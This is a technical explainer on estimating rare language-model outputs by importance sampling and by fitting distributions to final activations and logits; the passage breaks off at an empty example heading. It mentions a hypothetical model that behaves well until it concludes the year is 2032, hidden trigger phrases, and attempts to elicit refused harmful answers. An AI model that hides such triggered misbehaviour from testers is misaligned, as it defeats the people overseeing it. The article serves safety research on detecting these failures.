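# Predicting rare language model outputs by fitting distributions to final activations and logits

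## Estimating how often a language model outputs a rare token

Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often a machine learning model produces an output that is too rare to appear in any practical number of trials. For instance, a language model might answer with a certain word on one input in a billion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two approaches to the problem in small language models. Importance sampling, an old statistical technique, samples the inputs that produce the rare output more often than they would normally occur, then corrects the estimate for this. Activation extrapolation, which the paper introduced, runs the model on ordinary inputs only, fits a simple probability distribution to numbers inside the model, and uses that distribution to calculate the rare output's probability. The work came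 from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical research on how to make AI systems behave as intended.

### Logits, final activations and the acceptance region

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. To predict the next token, it computes a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. At temperature 0, the model outputs the token with the highest logit. At higher temperatures, it picks at random, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to be picked. Wu and Hilton use temperature 0, so the same input always produces the same output.

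Write $t$ for the target token, the one whose frequency is in question, and $z_i(x)$ for the logit of token $i$ on input $x$. If inputs come from a distribution $D$, the quantity to estimate is

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\Big[\, z_t(x) > \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x) \Big].$$

The only randomness in this formula comes from the choice of input. $p$ therefore differs from the probability that a model gives to a possible next token after one particular input, which can be computed directly from the logits, however small it is. For example, a token whose logit is a close second on every input has $p = 0$, although the model would often output it at a higher temperature. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, but studies the distribution of outputs for a single query. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested, gave a harmful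 answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it always took the top-scoring token. With 10,000 answers sampled per query at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries.

$p$ therefore depends on both the model and the input distribution. The rate at which a model outputs *tree* is defined only for a given distribution of inputs, such as random strings of hexadecimal digits or random English words.

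The last step of the model's computation gives the event a simple shape. Just before it produces logits, the model has condensed the whole input into one vector $v(x)$, the final activation. The unembedding matrix then turns this vector into logits. The matrix holds one vector $w_i$ per token, and the logit of token $i$ is the dot product $w_i \cdot v(x)$. The target therefore beats rival $i$ exactly when

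$$(w_t - w_i) \cdot v(x) > 0.$$

For a fixed rival, the vectors that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The target is the output when the inequality holds for every rival, so $v(x)$ must lie in the intersection of these half-spaces, called the acceptance region.

The region of activations that produce a target token is easiest to picture with two-dimensional activations and three tokens. Suppose the target has unembedding vector $w_t = (1, 0)$ and the competing tokens have $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The target's logit is higher than the first competitor's when $v_1 > v_2$ and higher than the second's when $2v_1 + v_2 > 0$. Together, these conditions define a wedge in the plane. For example, the activation $(3, 1)$ is inside the wedge because it gives the target a logit of 3 and the competitors logits of 1 and −4.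 In a real model, the region has hundreds of dimensions or more and up to one flat side per competing token, but it is still convex, meaning that the straight line between any two activations in the region stays inside it. For any point outside a convex region, exactly one point on the boundary is closest, so there is a single shortest path from a typical activation to the region that produces the target.

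The choice of activation matters because flat walls are guaranteed only for the vector after a rescaling operation called LayerNorm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the vector one step earlier, before LayerNorm.

### Why counting fails

The obvious way to estimate $p$ is to draw $N$ inputs, run the model on each and count the hits. The expected number of hits is $Np$, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) notes for the same kind of problem. Wu and Hilton allowed each estimator roughly the computation of 65,536 model runs and looked at target tokens with $p$ between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. At $p = 10^{-5}$, that many samples produce 0.66 hits on average, and about half of all attempts produce none. At $p = 10^{-9}$, the average is 0.000066 hits. It would take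 some 15,000 repetitions to expect a single hit, and a repetition that produced one would give an estimate of 1 in 65,536, which is about 15,000 times too high.

A count of zero suggests only that $p$ is below about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-hundred-thousand event from a one-in-a-billion event. Estimating $p$ to within about ten percent takes on the order of 100 hits, which at $p = 10^{-9}$ means $10^{11}$ runs. For very small models, researchers can sample on this scale once to establish the true $p$ and check estimators that use less compute against it, but doing so routinely for a large model would be impractical.

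Developers nonetheless use counting in practice. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes running a candidate model on realistic conversations to see how it is likely to behave after release. According to the news site The Decoder, the company tested the method on roughly 1.3 million conversations. A behavior with a probability of $10^{-9}$ per conversation would appear 0.0013 times on average in a set of that size.

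Rare outputs matter partly because language models answer so many queries. Angell and colleagues note that a model which answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, will produce one harmful output a day on average. People now send language models billions of queries daily, and at a billion queries a day, a probability of $10^{-9}$ per query also gives an average of one harmful output a day.

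The other reason is that an event that almost never happens on test inputs may be common on later inputs, because an attacker chose them or because the world has changed. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could feed it fake newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model may notice that the details are inconsistent. Hilton proposes randomizing whatever the tester cannot get right, such as the president's name, so that at least a tiny fraction of the inputs would convince the model. The tester then needs a method that can detect that fraction without sampling an input from it.

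Single tokens are not a very realistic stand-in for such behavior. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that a filter could block any particular token, whereas the behaviors that matter probably involve long outputs or actions in the world. Its general version of the problem replaces "the output is $t$" with any yes-or-no property of the output that a computer can check. The single-token version keeps the central difficulty, a well-defined event that is too rare to sample, and its acceptance region has a simple geometry.

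### Importance sampling

If the event is too rare under $D$, one can draw inputs from a different distribution $Q$ under which it is common, and then correct for the switch. Let $\mathbf{1}_t(x)$ equal 1 when the model outputs $t$ on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. Provided that $Q$ gives some probability to every input that triggers the target under $D$,

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}_t(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}_t(x)\right].$$

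The estimate weights each hit by $D(x)/Q(x)$, which is small for inputs that are much more common under $Q$ than under $D$. Suppose triggering inputs make up one in a billion under $D$ and one in a hundred under $Q$, and $Q$ boosts each of them by the same factor. Then 65,536 samples from $Q$ contain about 655 hits, each with weight $10^{-7}$, and the average over all samples is about $10^{-9}$, the correct value. But a sample that does not trigger the target contributes zero whatever its weight, so if the search for a good $Q$ never reaches a triggering input, the estimate is 0. Parulekar and Liu report that this often happens for the rarest tokens. The formula is still correct on average, but that average then depends on a few very unlikely runs that would return enormous values, which doesn't help someone whose only run returned 0.

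### Estimating without an example

Wu and Hilton use a hash function to show that an event's probability can be easy to estimate even when no feasible search can find an input that produces the event. SHA-256 is a standard procedure that scrambles an input into 256 bits, and cryptographers rely on it being practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input whose hash is 256 zeros, so importance sampling returns 0. But each of the 256 bits is zero about half the time, so a sensible estimate of the probability is about $2^{-256}$, or roughly $10^{-77}$.

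*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) explains the assumptions behind that one line. If we treat the inputs to each operation inside SHA-256 as independent, essentially every intermediate value comes out uniformly random, including each bit of the output. If we also treat the output bits as independent, their probabilities multiply. Both steps rely on the presumption of independence rather than a proof. Under this presumption, if we have estimates for the probabilities of $A$ and $B$ and no information about how they are related, we estimate the probability of both as the product, and revise the estimate if we find a connection.

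The result is a best guess rather than a measurement. If the possible inputs are the $2^{256}$ strings of 256 bits, the same reasoning gives a chance of about $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, that at least one of them hashes to all zeros. There is a chance of about 37% that none does, in which case the true probability is exactly zero. The figure $2^{-256}$ is the correct average over all possible outputs, and it is the best estimate anyone can make for a particular output without inverting the function.

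Mathematicians reason this way about prime numbers, where presuming independence has often worked well but can also fail. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability of about $1/\ln N$. If we presume that "$x$ is prime" and "$x + 2$ is prime" are independent, the share of numbers that begin a pair of twin primes should be about $1/\ln^2 N$. Accounting for known connections between the two events, such as the fact that $x + 2$ is odd whenever $x$ is, raises this estimate by about 30%. The same argument gives $1/\ln^2 N$ for $x$ and $x + 1$ too, but that estimate is badly wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

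When the presumption of independence holds, estimating a rare event's probability can take far fewer samples. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers an event that occurs only if three independent conditions are met, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities, whose product is $10^{-18}$. Seeing the event once by direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$ samples. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be $10^{-6}$, and the product would be too low by a factor of a trillion. An unnoticed positive correlation between the conditions makes the estimate too low, and an unnoticed negative one, as with $x$ and $x + 1$, makes it too high.

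Activation extrapolation estimates how often a language model outputs a rare target token by fitting a distribution to the model's final activations or logits. One records these values on a modest number of ordinary inputs and fits a distribution from a chosen family to them. The estimate, $\hat p$, is the probability, under the fitted distribution, that the target has the highest logit. None of the recorded inputs has to produce the target, because the fitted distribution can give probability to outcomes that don't appear in the data. According to the conference slides *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, a formula sometimes gives this probability without further sampling. Wu and Hilton built two such estimators. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each final activation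 into two parts and assumes that the parts are independent. Importance sampling beat both in their tests, so the case for activation extrapolation rests on situations where importance sampling finds no inputs that produce the target.

Such situations matter most for training. The standard way to remove a rare failure is adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that cause the failure and developers train the model on them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that this method stops working once failures become so rare that the testers cannot find any. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate has the same problem, because the training signal also comes from inputs that cause the failure. An estimate from a fitted distribution can be above zero even when no such input has been found, and if it is a differentiable function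 of the model's parameters, gradient descent can lower it.

This would not protect against a model that is triggered only by one specific input that the testers don't know of and couldn't construct, because no estimate over the testers' distribution would reveal much about it. Even within that distribution, lowering $\hat p$ lowers $p$ only to the extent that the fitted distribution is accurate inside the acceptance region, and at these probabilities there are usually no samples in that region to check it against.

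## Fitting a Gaussian to the gap between the target and the top rival logit

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) reduces each input to a single number, the logit margin. This is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among its rivals:

$$m(x) = z_t(x) - \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x).$$

The model outputs the target exactly when the margin is positive, so $p = \Pr[m(x) > 0]$. For a rare token, the margin is negative on practically every input one could sample. GLD uses the average and the spread of those negative margins to estimate how often the margin would rise above zero. The procedure has three steps:

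1. Run the model on $n$ ordinary inputs and record the margin on each.
2. Compute the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the recorded margins.
3. Treat the margin as Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation, and compute the probability that it is positive:

$$\hat p = \Pr\big[\mathcal N(\mu, \sigma^2) > 0\big] = \Phi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. If a token's margin averages −12 with a standard deviation of 2.4, zero lies five standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. The estimate is cheap to compute. Every run of the model produces the logits of all tokens, so one batch of inputs serves every possible target.

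Wu's (2025) thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, reuses the 2024 experiments and presents GLD as a simple baseline. Its definition differs slightly from the one above because the maximum runs over all tokens, including the target. The recorded gap is therefore zero whenever the target has the largest logit, and it is never positive. A Gaussian is an odd choice for a quantity that cannot exceed zero, but for rare tokens the cap makes almost no difference to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The two definitions disagree only on inputs where the target has the largest logit, and a batch of 65,536 contains fewer than one of those on average. If a batch did contain one, with a margin one standard deviation above zero, recording it as zero would change $\sigma$ by less than 0.01% and $\mu$ by even less. Parulekar and Liu leave the target out of the maximum in their estimator,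 which removes the cap.

### The formula behind the published score

Wu and Hilton did not score $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$ itself. The estimate they scored was

$$\hat p = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a\mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}\right)^2 + b\right) + c,$$

with four adjustable constants. The exponential has the shape of the Gaussian density, which Wu justifies by noting that the density approximates the tail probability well far from the mean. That is accurate enough here. With $a = 1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.71$, $b = -2.6$ and the other two constants at zero, the formula stays within about 17% of the exact Gaussian probability all the way from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$.

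The constants matter more than the shape, because Wu and Hilton did not fix them at those values. They chose the constants to minimize the benchmark's loss, which requires the true probabilities. Each constant gives the formula a way to depart from a Gaussian:

- $a$ rescales the distance to zero. Lowering it from 0.71 to 0.64 has the same effect as making every token's $\sigma$ 10% larger.
- $b$ multiplies the exponential part of every estimate by the same factor.
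- $\varepsilon$ adds a fixed amount to every $\sigma$, which matters most for tokens whose margins barely vary.
- $c$ sets a floor under the estimates.

To limit overfitting, the benchmark used leave-one-out cross-validation, scoring each token with constants fitted to the other tokens for the same input distribution. Each estimate therefore didn't use the token's own true probability, but it did use those of about 255 other tokens, which came from running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Parulekar and Liu object to the similar correction applied to the other estimators, because anyone who needed to estimate a low probability in practice would not have these true values. The objection applies at least as strongly to GLD, where the correction is built into the estimator.

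The published score therefore measures something other than Gaussian extrapolation. If $\varepsilon$ and $c$ are zero, the formula becomes

$$\ln \hat p = b - a^2 (\mu/\sigma)^2,$$

which is a straight line in $(\mu/\sigma)^2$. Fitting the constants amounts to drawing this line through tokens whose probabilities are already known and reading the held-out token off it. If every token's margin had, say, the same heavier-than-Gaussian tail, the line would tilt to absorb most of the error, and GLD could score well although the Gaussian assumption was false. What the fit cannot absorb is error that varies from token to token. Since GLD scored barely better than a constant guess even with this help, that kind of error was probably large, and $\mu/\sigma$ a poor guide to which tokens were rarer.

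The thesis plots examples of uncorrected estimates for Quadratic Logit Decomposition and the two importance sampling methods, but not for GLD. Parulekar and Liu later scored estimators without the correction but did not rerun GLD. So the published loss is not direct evidence of how far $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$ is from the true probability, or in which direction.

A practical version of GLD could fit the constants on more common tokens. Parulekar and Liu chose the settings of their own estimator on tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, which ordinary sampling can measure with a modest number of samples. Doing the same for GLD would require assuming that the same line continues down to $10^{-9}$.

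### How errors in the spread grow

A Gaussian's tail falls so steeply that the benchmark's whole range of probabilities fits into a narrow range of $|\mu|/\sigma$. The mean is 4.26 standard deviations below zero for a probability of $10^{-5}$ and 6.00 below for $10^{-9}$, so a ten-thousandfold difference in probability corresponds to a shift of only 1.73 standard deviations. The table shows the effect of a 10% error in $\sigma$ when the margin really is Gaussian.

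| True $\lvert\mu\rvert/\sigma$ | True $p$ | Estimate if $\sigma$ is 10% too large | Estimate if $\sigma$ is 10% too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.26 | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 5 times too high | 9 times too low |
| 5.00 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 10 times too high | 21 times too low |
| 6.00 | $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 25 times too high | 75 times too low |

Random error in measuring $\sigma$ has little effect on the estimate. With 65,536 samples from a Gaussian, the measured standard deviation is typically within about 0.3% of the true one, which shifts an estimate at six standard deviations by only about 10%. A larger error can arise if the real margin is not Gaussian, because $\sigma$ then describes how the margin varies around its average, where nearly all the samples are, and the part of the distribution above zero may follow a different curve. A mismatch equivalent to a 10% change in $\sigma$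 would be hard to notice in a histogram of the margins, and more data would not remove it.

### A margin that is not Gaussian when the logits are

The margin would generally not be Gaussian even if every logit were. Suppose that the target's logit is always 0 and that it has two rivals, whose logits are independent Gaussians with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The target wins only if both rivals fall below 0. The margin can be written as

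$$m = \min(g_1, g_2) - 4,$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are independent standard Gaussians. The true probability is easy to compute, since each rival falls below 0 with probability $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$, and both do so with the square of that, or $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$.

GLD would fit one Gaussian to the gap between the target and the top rival instead of modeling the two rivals separately. The minimum of two independent standard Gaussians has mean $-1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx -0.564$ and variance $1 - 1/\pi \approx 0.682$. The fit therefore has $\mu = -4.564$ and $\sigma = 0.826$, so zero is 5.53 standard deviations above the mean. This gives an estimate of $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$, which is 16 times too high.

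The error grows with the number of rivals. With ten independent rivals, each falling below the target with a probability of about 0.126, the true probability is again $10^{-9}$, but the Gaussian fit gives about $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$, which is about 2,400 times too high. Real rivals' logits are computed from the same final activation, so they are usually correlated, which makes the error smaller than for independent rivals. If the rivals' logits always rose and fell by the same amount, the same rival would always have the highest logit and the error would disappear.

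The general reason is that the margin is a concave function of the final activation $v$. The target's lead over rival $i$ is $(w_t - w_i) \cdot v$, which is linear in $v$, and the margin is the smallest of these leads. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so as $v$ moves in a straight line, the margin's slope can only stay the same or decrease. As $v$ moves towards the acceptance region, the target may quickly overtake the top rival, but a different rival then becomes the top one and limits further gains. In the other direction, a single rival with a very high logit is enough to make the margin very negative. Low margins therefore spread out more than high ones. The standard deviation is computed from both, so very low margins on some inputs raise the estimate of how often the target has the highest logit.

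If the activations are Gaussian and the margin $m$ is a concave function of them, Ehrhard's inequality implies that $\Phi^{-1}(\Pr[m > s])$ is a concave function of the threshold $s$. GLD fits a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the margin, for which the same plot is a straight line that crosses the concave curve. Unless the margin is exactly Gaussian, the curve eventually falls below this line, so GLD's estimate is too high for thresholds far enough above the mean.

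### Heavy tails and separate triggers

However, Wu reports that activations in trained models are "highly non-Gaussian in our setting", especially when the inputs come from a small set of possibilities. This undermined an earlier attempt in the same project to track means and covariances through the network layer by layer. It also means the estimate is not guaranteed to be too high, because the activations' departure from a Gaussian shape can easily outweigh the effect of taking a minimum.

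GLD's estimate can be far too low if the margin follows a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped distribution whose tails fall off as a power of the distance instead of exponentially or faster. With five degrees of freedom, doubling a large distance from the mean divides the probability of exceeding it by about 32. Such a margin exceeds its mean by more than five standard deviations with probability $7 \times 10^{-4}$. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance does so with probability $3 \times 10^{-7}$, so GLD's estimate would be about 2,300 times too low. At six standard deviations, it would be about 290,000 times too low. Parulekar and Liu found signs of the same problem in a related estimator, which badly underestimated the probabilities of many tokens on one input distribution when they used a Gaussian instead of a Student-t.

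Only the upper tail of the margin contains inputs that produce the target, but the lower tail also affects the Gaussian fit. If the target logit is unusually far below the top rival on a few inputs, those inputs lower $\mu$ but also increase $\sigma$. The larger $\sigma$ can raise the estimated probability of the target even though the model is no more likely to produce it.

A separate trigger for the target may leave no trace in a large sample, whereas a heavy upper tail leaves at least some. Suppose the margin is Gaussian with its mean seven standard deviations below zero on almost all inputs, but one input in a million contains a phrase that makes the model output the target. The true probability is then about $10^{-6}$. A batch of 65,536 inputs has a 94% chance of missing the phrase, in which case GLD returns $1.3 \times 10^{-12}$, nearly a million times too low. This error can't be detected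 from the recorded margins, because none of them come from inputs that contain the phrase.

Training the model to lower the estimate may not remove the trigger either. Gradient descent could drive $\hat p$ towards zero just by making the margin less variable on ordinary inputs, while $p$ stays at one in a million.

### Extrapolating from where the event is visible

GLD estimates its two parameters from the bulk of the distribution, where almost all samples lie and the event does not occur. The alternative is to fit only the most extreme observations, assuming that they resemble the even more extreme ones missing from a sample this small. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on the same data in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, although they modelled output probabilities rather than activations.

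They took 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries designed to elicit the answer to each. For each query $x$, they measured the elicitation probability $q(x)$, the chance that the model's output shows the harmful behavior. In most of their experiments, this was the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which a single run of the model provides. They then converted it to a score,

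$$\psi(x) = -\ln(-\ln q(x)),$$

which increases with $q(x)$ and spreads out probabilities close to zero. The aim was to predict the highest scores among tens of thousands of queries from a sample of 100 to 1,000.

Their baseline fitted a Gaussian to the mean and standard deviation of all the scores in the sample, just as GLD does with margins. (They call it log-normal, because it makes $-\ln q$ log-normal.) Their main method used only the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, shows that the largest of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assumed the type called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the probability of exceeding a high score is approximately linear:

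$$\ln \Pr[\psi > s] \approx \alpha s + \beta.$$

They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it. They expected a Gumbel tail partly by analogy with scaling laws, the regular way a model's error falls as training grows, so the main support for this assumption is that the forecasts worked.

The comparison closest to the single-token problem comes from Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. Like $p$, this fraction is the chance that a random input pushes a continuous quantity past a fixed point. They made these forecasts only when the fraction was smaller than one over the sample size. On average, the tail fit was off by 0.76 to 0.84 orders of magnitude (a factor of 6 or 7), and the Gaussian by 3.3 to 4.0 (a factor of roughly 2,000 to 11,000). When they instead predicted the highest elicitation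 probability among up to 90,000 queries, the gap between the two methods' errors was much smaller, with the tail fit off by 1.7 orders of magnitude and the Gaussian by 2.4. The Gaussian forecast was too low in 72% of these cases, and the tail fit in 34%.

The two gaps differ for the same reason that GLD is so sensitive to $\sigma$. The Gaussian only moderately underestimated the top scores, but in the tail a small error in the score corresponds to a large error in the probability of exceeding it. Going from 100 to 1,000 sampled queries reduced the tail fit's error on the highest elicitation probability by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the Gaussian's by only 0.08. A larger sample gives more precise estimates of the mean and standard deviation, but neither was the source of the Gaussian's error.

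In a second set of experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast how system prompts affect a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about topics such as seeking power. The tail fit was more accurate on individual questions, but the two methods had similar errors when the score combined answers to ten questions.

Fitting a line to the largest margins would not automatically fix GLD either. If the margins are Gaussian, the ten highest of 65,536 samples lie roughly 3.6 to 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. The logarithm of a Gaussian tail keeps getting steeper, so a line that matches its height and slope at 3.8 standard deviations overestimates the probability at six by a factor of about ten. The logarithm of a Student-t tail flattens out instead, so the line underestimates the probability. In both cases, ten points determine the slope only to within about 30%, which leaves an uncertainty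 of about one and a half orders of magnitude when extrapolating from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-9}$. Jones and colleagues, who extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, note that their forecasts depend noticeably on which queries are sampled. A tail fit also misses the one-in-a-million phrase unless the inputs with the highest margins happen to resemble it.

Angell and colleagues tested the same statistical theory under easier conditions. They used estimates of each query's risk to predict the worst risk among unseen queries, fitting on 30% of 7,725 paraphrased queries and testing on the other 70%. The test set was only a little more than twice the size of the fitting set, so they did not have to extrapolate far.

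Another way to observe the event is to change the model instead of looking for more extreme inputs. Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from 2026, estimates how often a model complies with a given harmful prompt by blending the model with a less safe version. The published test used Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, and a copy altered to stop refusing requests. At each token, the method samples from a weighted average of the two models' logits, where the weight $\alpha$ is 0 for the altered model and 1 for the original. Compliance is common when $\alpha$ is near 0, so a few dozen outputs at each weight are enough to measure it. The method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, using only weights where the rate is below 50%, and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$.

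Among harmful prompts that the original model had refused 100 times in a row, the method identified those the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. It did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs. This test measures only whether the estimates rank prompts correctly, so estimates that were all ten times too high would score equally well.

The method needs a second, altered model that often does what the original rarely does. It also assumes that the logarithm of the rate is linear in $\alpha$, which so far has only been observed empirically. The method could fail if the two models misbehave in different ways. For example, the altered model might usually answer a harmful request directly, while the original, in its rare failures, writes the answer into a story. Blending in the altered model would make direct answers more common but may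 leave the stories as rare as before. A line fitted to the direct answers would then miss most of the original model's failures.

Jones and colleagues assume a shape for the upper tail of output probabilities across queries, and Logit Path Extrapolation assumes a smooth trend between two models on a single prompt. Neither approach fits a distribution to activations. Researchers can check both assumptions against cases where the behavior, or something close to it, occurs, but they cannot check GLD's assumption this way for the rarest tokens.

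## Splitting final activations into two parts and recombining them

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) builds $n^2$ artificial activations from $n$ real ones, then counts how many of the artificial ones would make the model output the target. The $n^2$ is why the method is called quadratic.

QLD cuts each final activation into two parts and joins the first part of every sample to the second part of every other sample. The target may require an unusual first part and an unusual second part. A modest sample can contain both on different inputs, even if no single input has both. Hilton illustrates the idea with colored shapes. Someone who has seen a red triangle and a blue circle, and who treats color and shape as separate properties, can add a blue triangle and a red circle to the collection.

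According to Hilton, QLD grew out of an attempt to model the logits as Gaussian. The model fit poorly in the tails, the part of the distribution that matters for rare outputs. Its main benefit turned out to be that it let the researchers split the logits into two parts, so they kept the split without the Gaussian assumption.

### The algorithm

QLD needs a model, a source of inputs, a target token $t$ and a sample size $n$, which was about 65,536 in the published tests.

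1. Run the model on $n$ ordinary inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and record the final activations $v_1, \dots, v_n$.
2. Compute their mean and covariance matrix:
$$\mu = \frac1n \sum_i v_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac1n \sum_i (v_i - \mu)(v_i - \mu)^\top.$$
3. Whiten the activations. Find a matrix $A$ with $AA^\top = \Sigma$ and compute $u_i = A^{-1}(v_i - \mu)$. The $u_i$ have mean zero, variance one in every direction and no correlations.
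4. Choose a direction $d$, a vector of length one in the whitened coordinates. Wu and Hilton use the direction of the shortest accepting vector, the point of the acceptance region closest to the mean in these coordinates.
5. Split each whitened sample into a number $a_i$, its position along $d$, and a vector $b_i$, everything else:
$$a_i = d \cdot u_i, \qquad b_i = u_i - a_i d.$$
6. Pair every $a_i$ with every $b_j$ and convert the result back to an ordinary activation:
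$$v_{ij} = A(a_i d + b_j) + \mu.$$
7. Report the fraction of these recombined samples that lie in the acceptance region:
$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n^2}\, \#\big\{(i,j) : v_{ij} \text{ gives the target the highest logit}\big\}.$$

The formula in step 6 can also be written as

$$v_{ij} = v_j + (a_i - a_j)\,Ad,$$

so a recombined sample is a real activation $v_j$ that has been moved along one fixed direction until its $a$ matches that of sample $i$. When $i = j$ it doesn't move, which means that the $n$ real samples are among the $n^2$ recombined ones.

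QLD counts as activation extrapolation because this procedure implicitly fits a distribution. Wu describes the fitted family as sums of two independent discrete random variables, one on a line and the other in the remaining dimensions. Each variable takes its $n$ observed values with equal probability. The fraction in step 7 is the exact probability of the target under that distribution, so the estimate varies only with which $n$ inputs were drawn.

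### Whitening in practice

The activation is split in whitened coordinates because components along perpendicular directions are uncorrelated there. In the model's own coordinates, they can be strongly correlated, for example if two entries of the activation tend to rise together. After whitening, the covariance between the components along any two unit vectors $e$ and $e'$ is $e \cdot e'$, which is zero exactly when the vectors are perpendicular. Everything in $b$ is therefore uncorrelated with $a$, but QLD needs the two to be independent, which is a stronger condition.

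Raw activations are far from white. In the same small models, Parulekar and Liu measured the variance of each of the 512 entries in the vector one step before the final activation. A few entries had far higher variance than the rest. Whitening made the variances much more even, including on activations not used to compute the transformation.

Many matrices $A$ satisfy $AA^\top = \Sigma$. Wu's version uses the triangular one given by the Cholesky decomposition. Another choice would rotate the whitened coordinates and the shortest accepting vector together, so the recombined activations would be the same.

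Before the decomposition, Wu adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to every diagonal entry of $\Sigma$. LayerNorm subtracts each vector's average from its entries, which forces one linear combination of the final activation's entries to be the same on every input. The activations then have zero variance in one direction, so without $\varepsilon$, $A$ would have no inverse. The same problem would arise in many directions if $n$ were smaller than the number of dimensions.

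The conference slides show QLD splitting the logits instead of the final activations, and leave out the whitening. Without whitening, the part of the logits along a given direction would usually be correlated with the perpendicular remainder. With whitening, splitting the logits is in principle equivalent to splitting the final activation, because the logits are a linear function of it. Hilton explains that the researchers used the final activation because it has far fewer dimensions (512, compared with 48,262 for the logits). QLD therefore uses the model's internals only at the very last step. When a listener asked in what sense this was a white-box method, Hilton said that the methods the Alignment Research Center hopes to develop would make much more use of the earlier layers.

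### Counting the pairs without listing them

The 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion pairs, and checking one pair directly means comparing the target's logit with 48,261 others. The shape of the acceptance region makes it unnecessary to check the pairs one at a time.

If we fix one remainder $b_j$ and vary $a$, the resulting activations lie on a straight line. A line can cross a convex region in only one unbroken stretch, so for each $b_j$ the values of $a$ that produce the target form a single interval $(\ell_j, r_j)$, which may be empty or extend indefinitely in one direction.

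Each rival token $k$ gives one limit on this interval. The target's lead over the rival on the real input is $z_t(x_j) - z_k(x_j)$. Moving the activation along the line changes the lead at a constant rate,

$$s_k = (w_t - w_k) \cdot Ad,$$

so the target beats rival $k$ when

$$z_t(x_j) - z_k(x_j) + (a - a_j)\,s_k > 0.$$

$a$ must be above $a_j - \big(z_t(x_j) - z_k(x_j)\big)/s_k$ if $s_k$ is positive, and below it if $s_k$ is negative. If $s_k$ is zero, moving along $d$ doesn't change the gap between the target's logit and the rival's, so no value of $a$ works if the rival beats the target on $x_j$. $\ell_j$ is the highest of the lower limits, and $r_j$ is the lowest of the upper limits.

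For each $b_j$, we still need to count how many of the sampled $a_i$ fall between $\ell_j$ and $r_j$. If the $a_i$ are sorted once at the start, binary search finds each end of the interval by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 16 steps for 65,536 values. Adding up the counts for all $b_j$ and dividing by $n^2$ gives exactly the same answer as checking every pair, but the work grows as $n \log n$ instead of $n^2$.

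Finding the intervals takes most of the remaining work. Parulekar and Liu report $3.34 \times 10^{12}$ arithmetic operations and 1.33 seconds per target for the two-layer model. Multiplying 65,536 vectors of length 512 by the unembedding matrix takes $3.24 \times 10^{12}$ operations, so that multiplication alone could account for nearly the whole total. An implementation with enough memory could do it once for all targets, because the inequality above uses only the logits of the real samples, which don't depend on the target. Storing these logits would take about 13 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

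The shortcut would not be reliable for activations taken before LayerNorm, where the accepted values of $a$ could form more than one interval.

### An example with five samples

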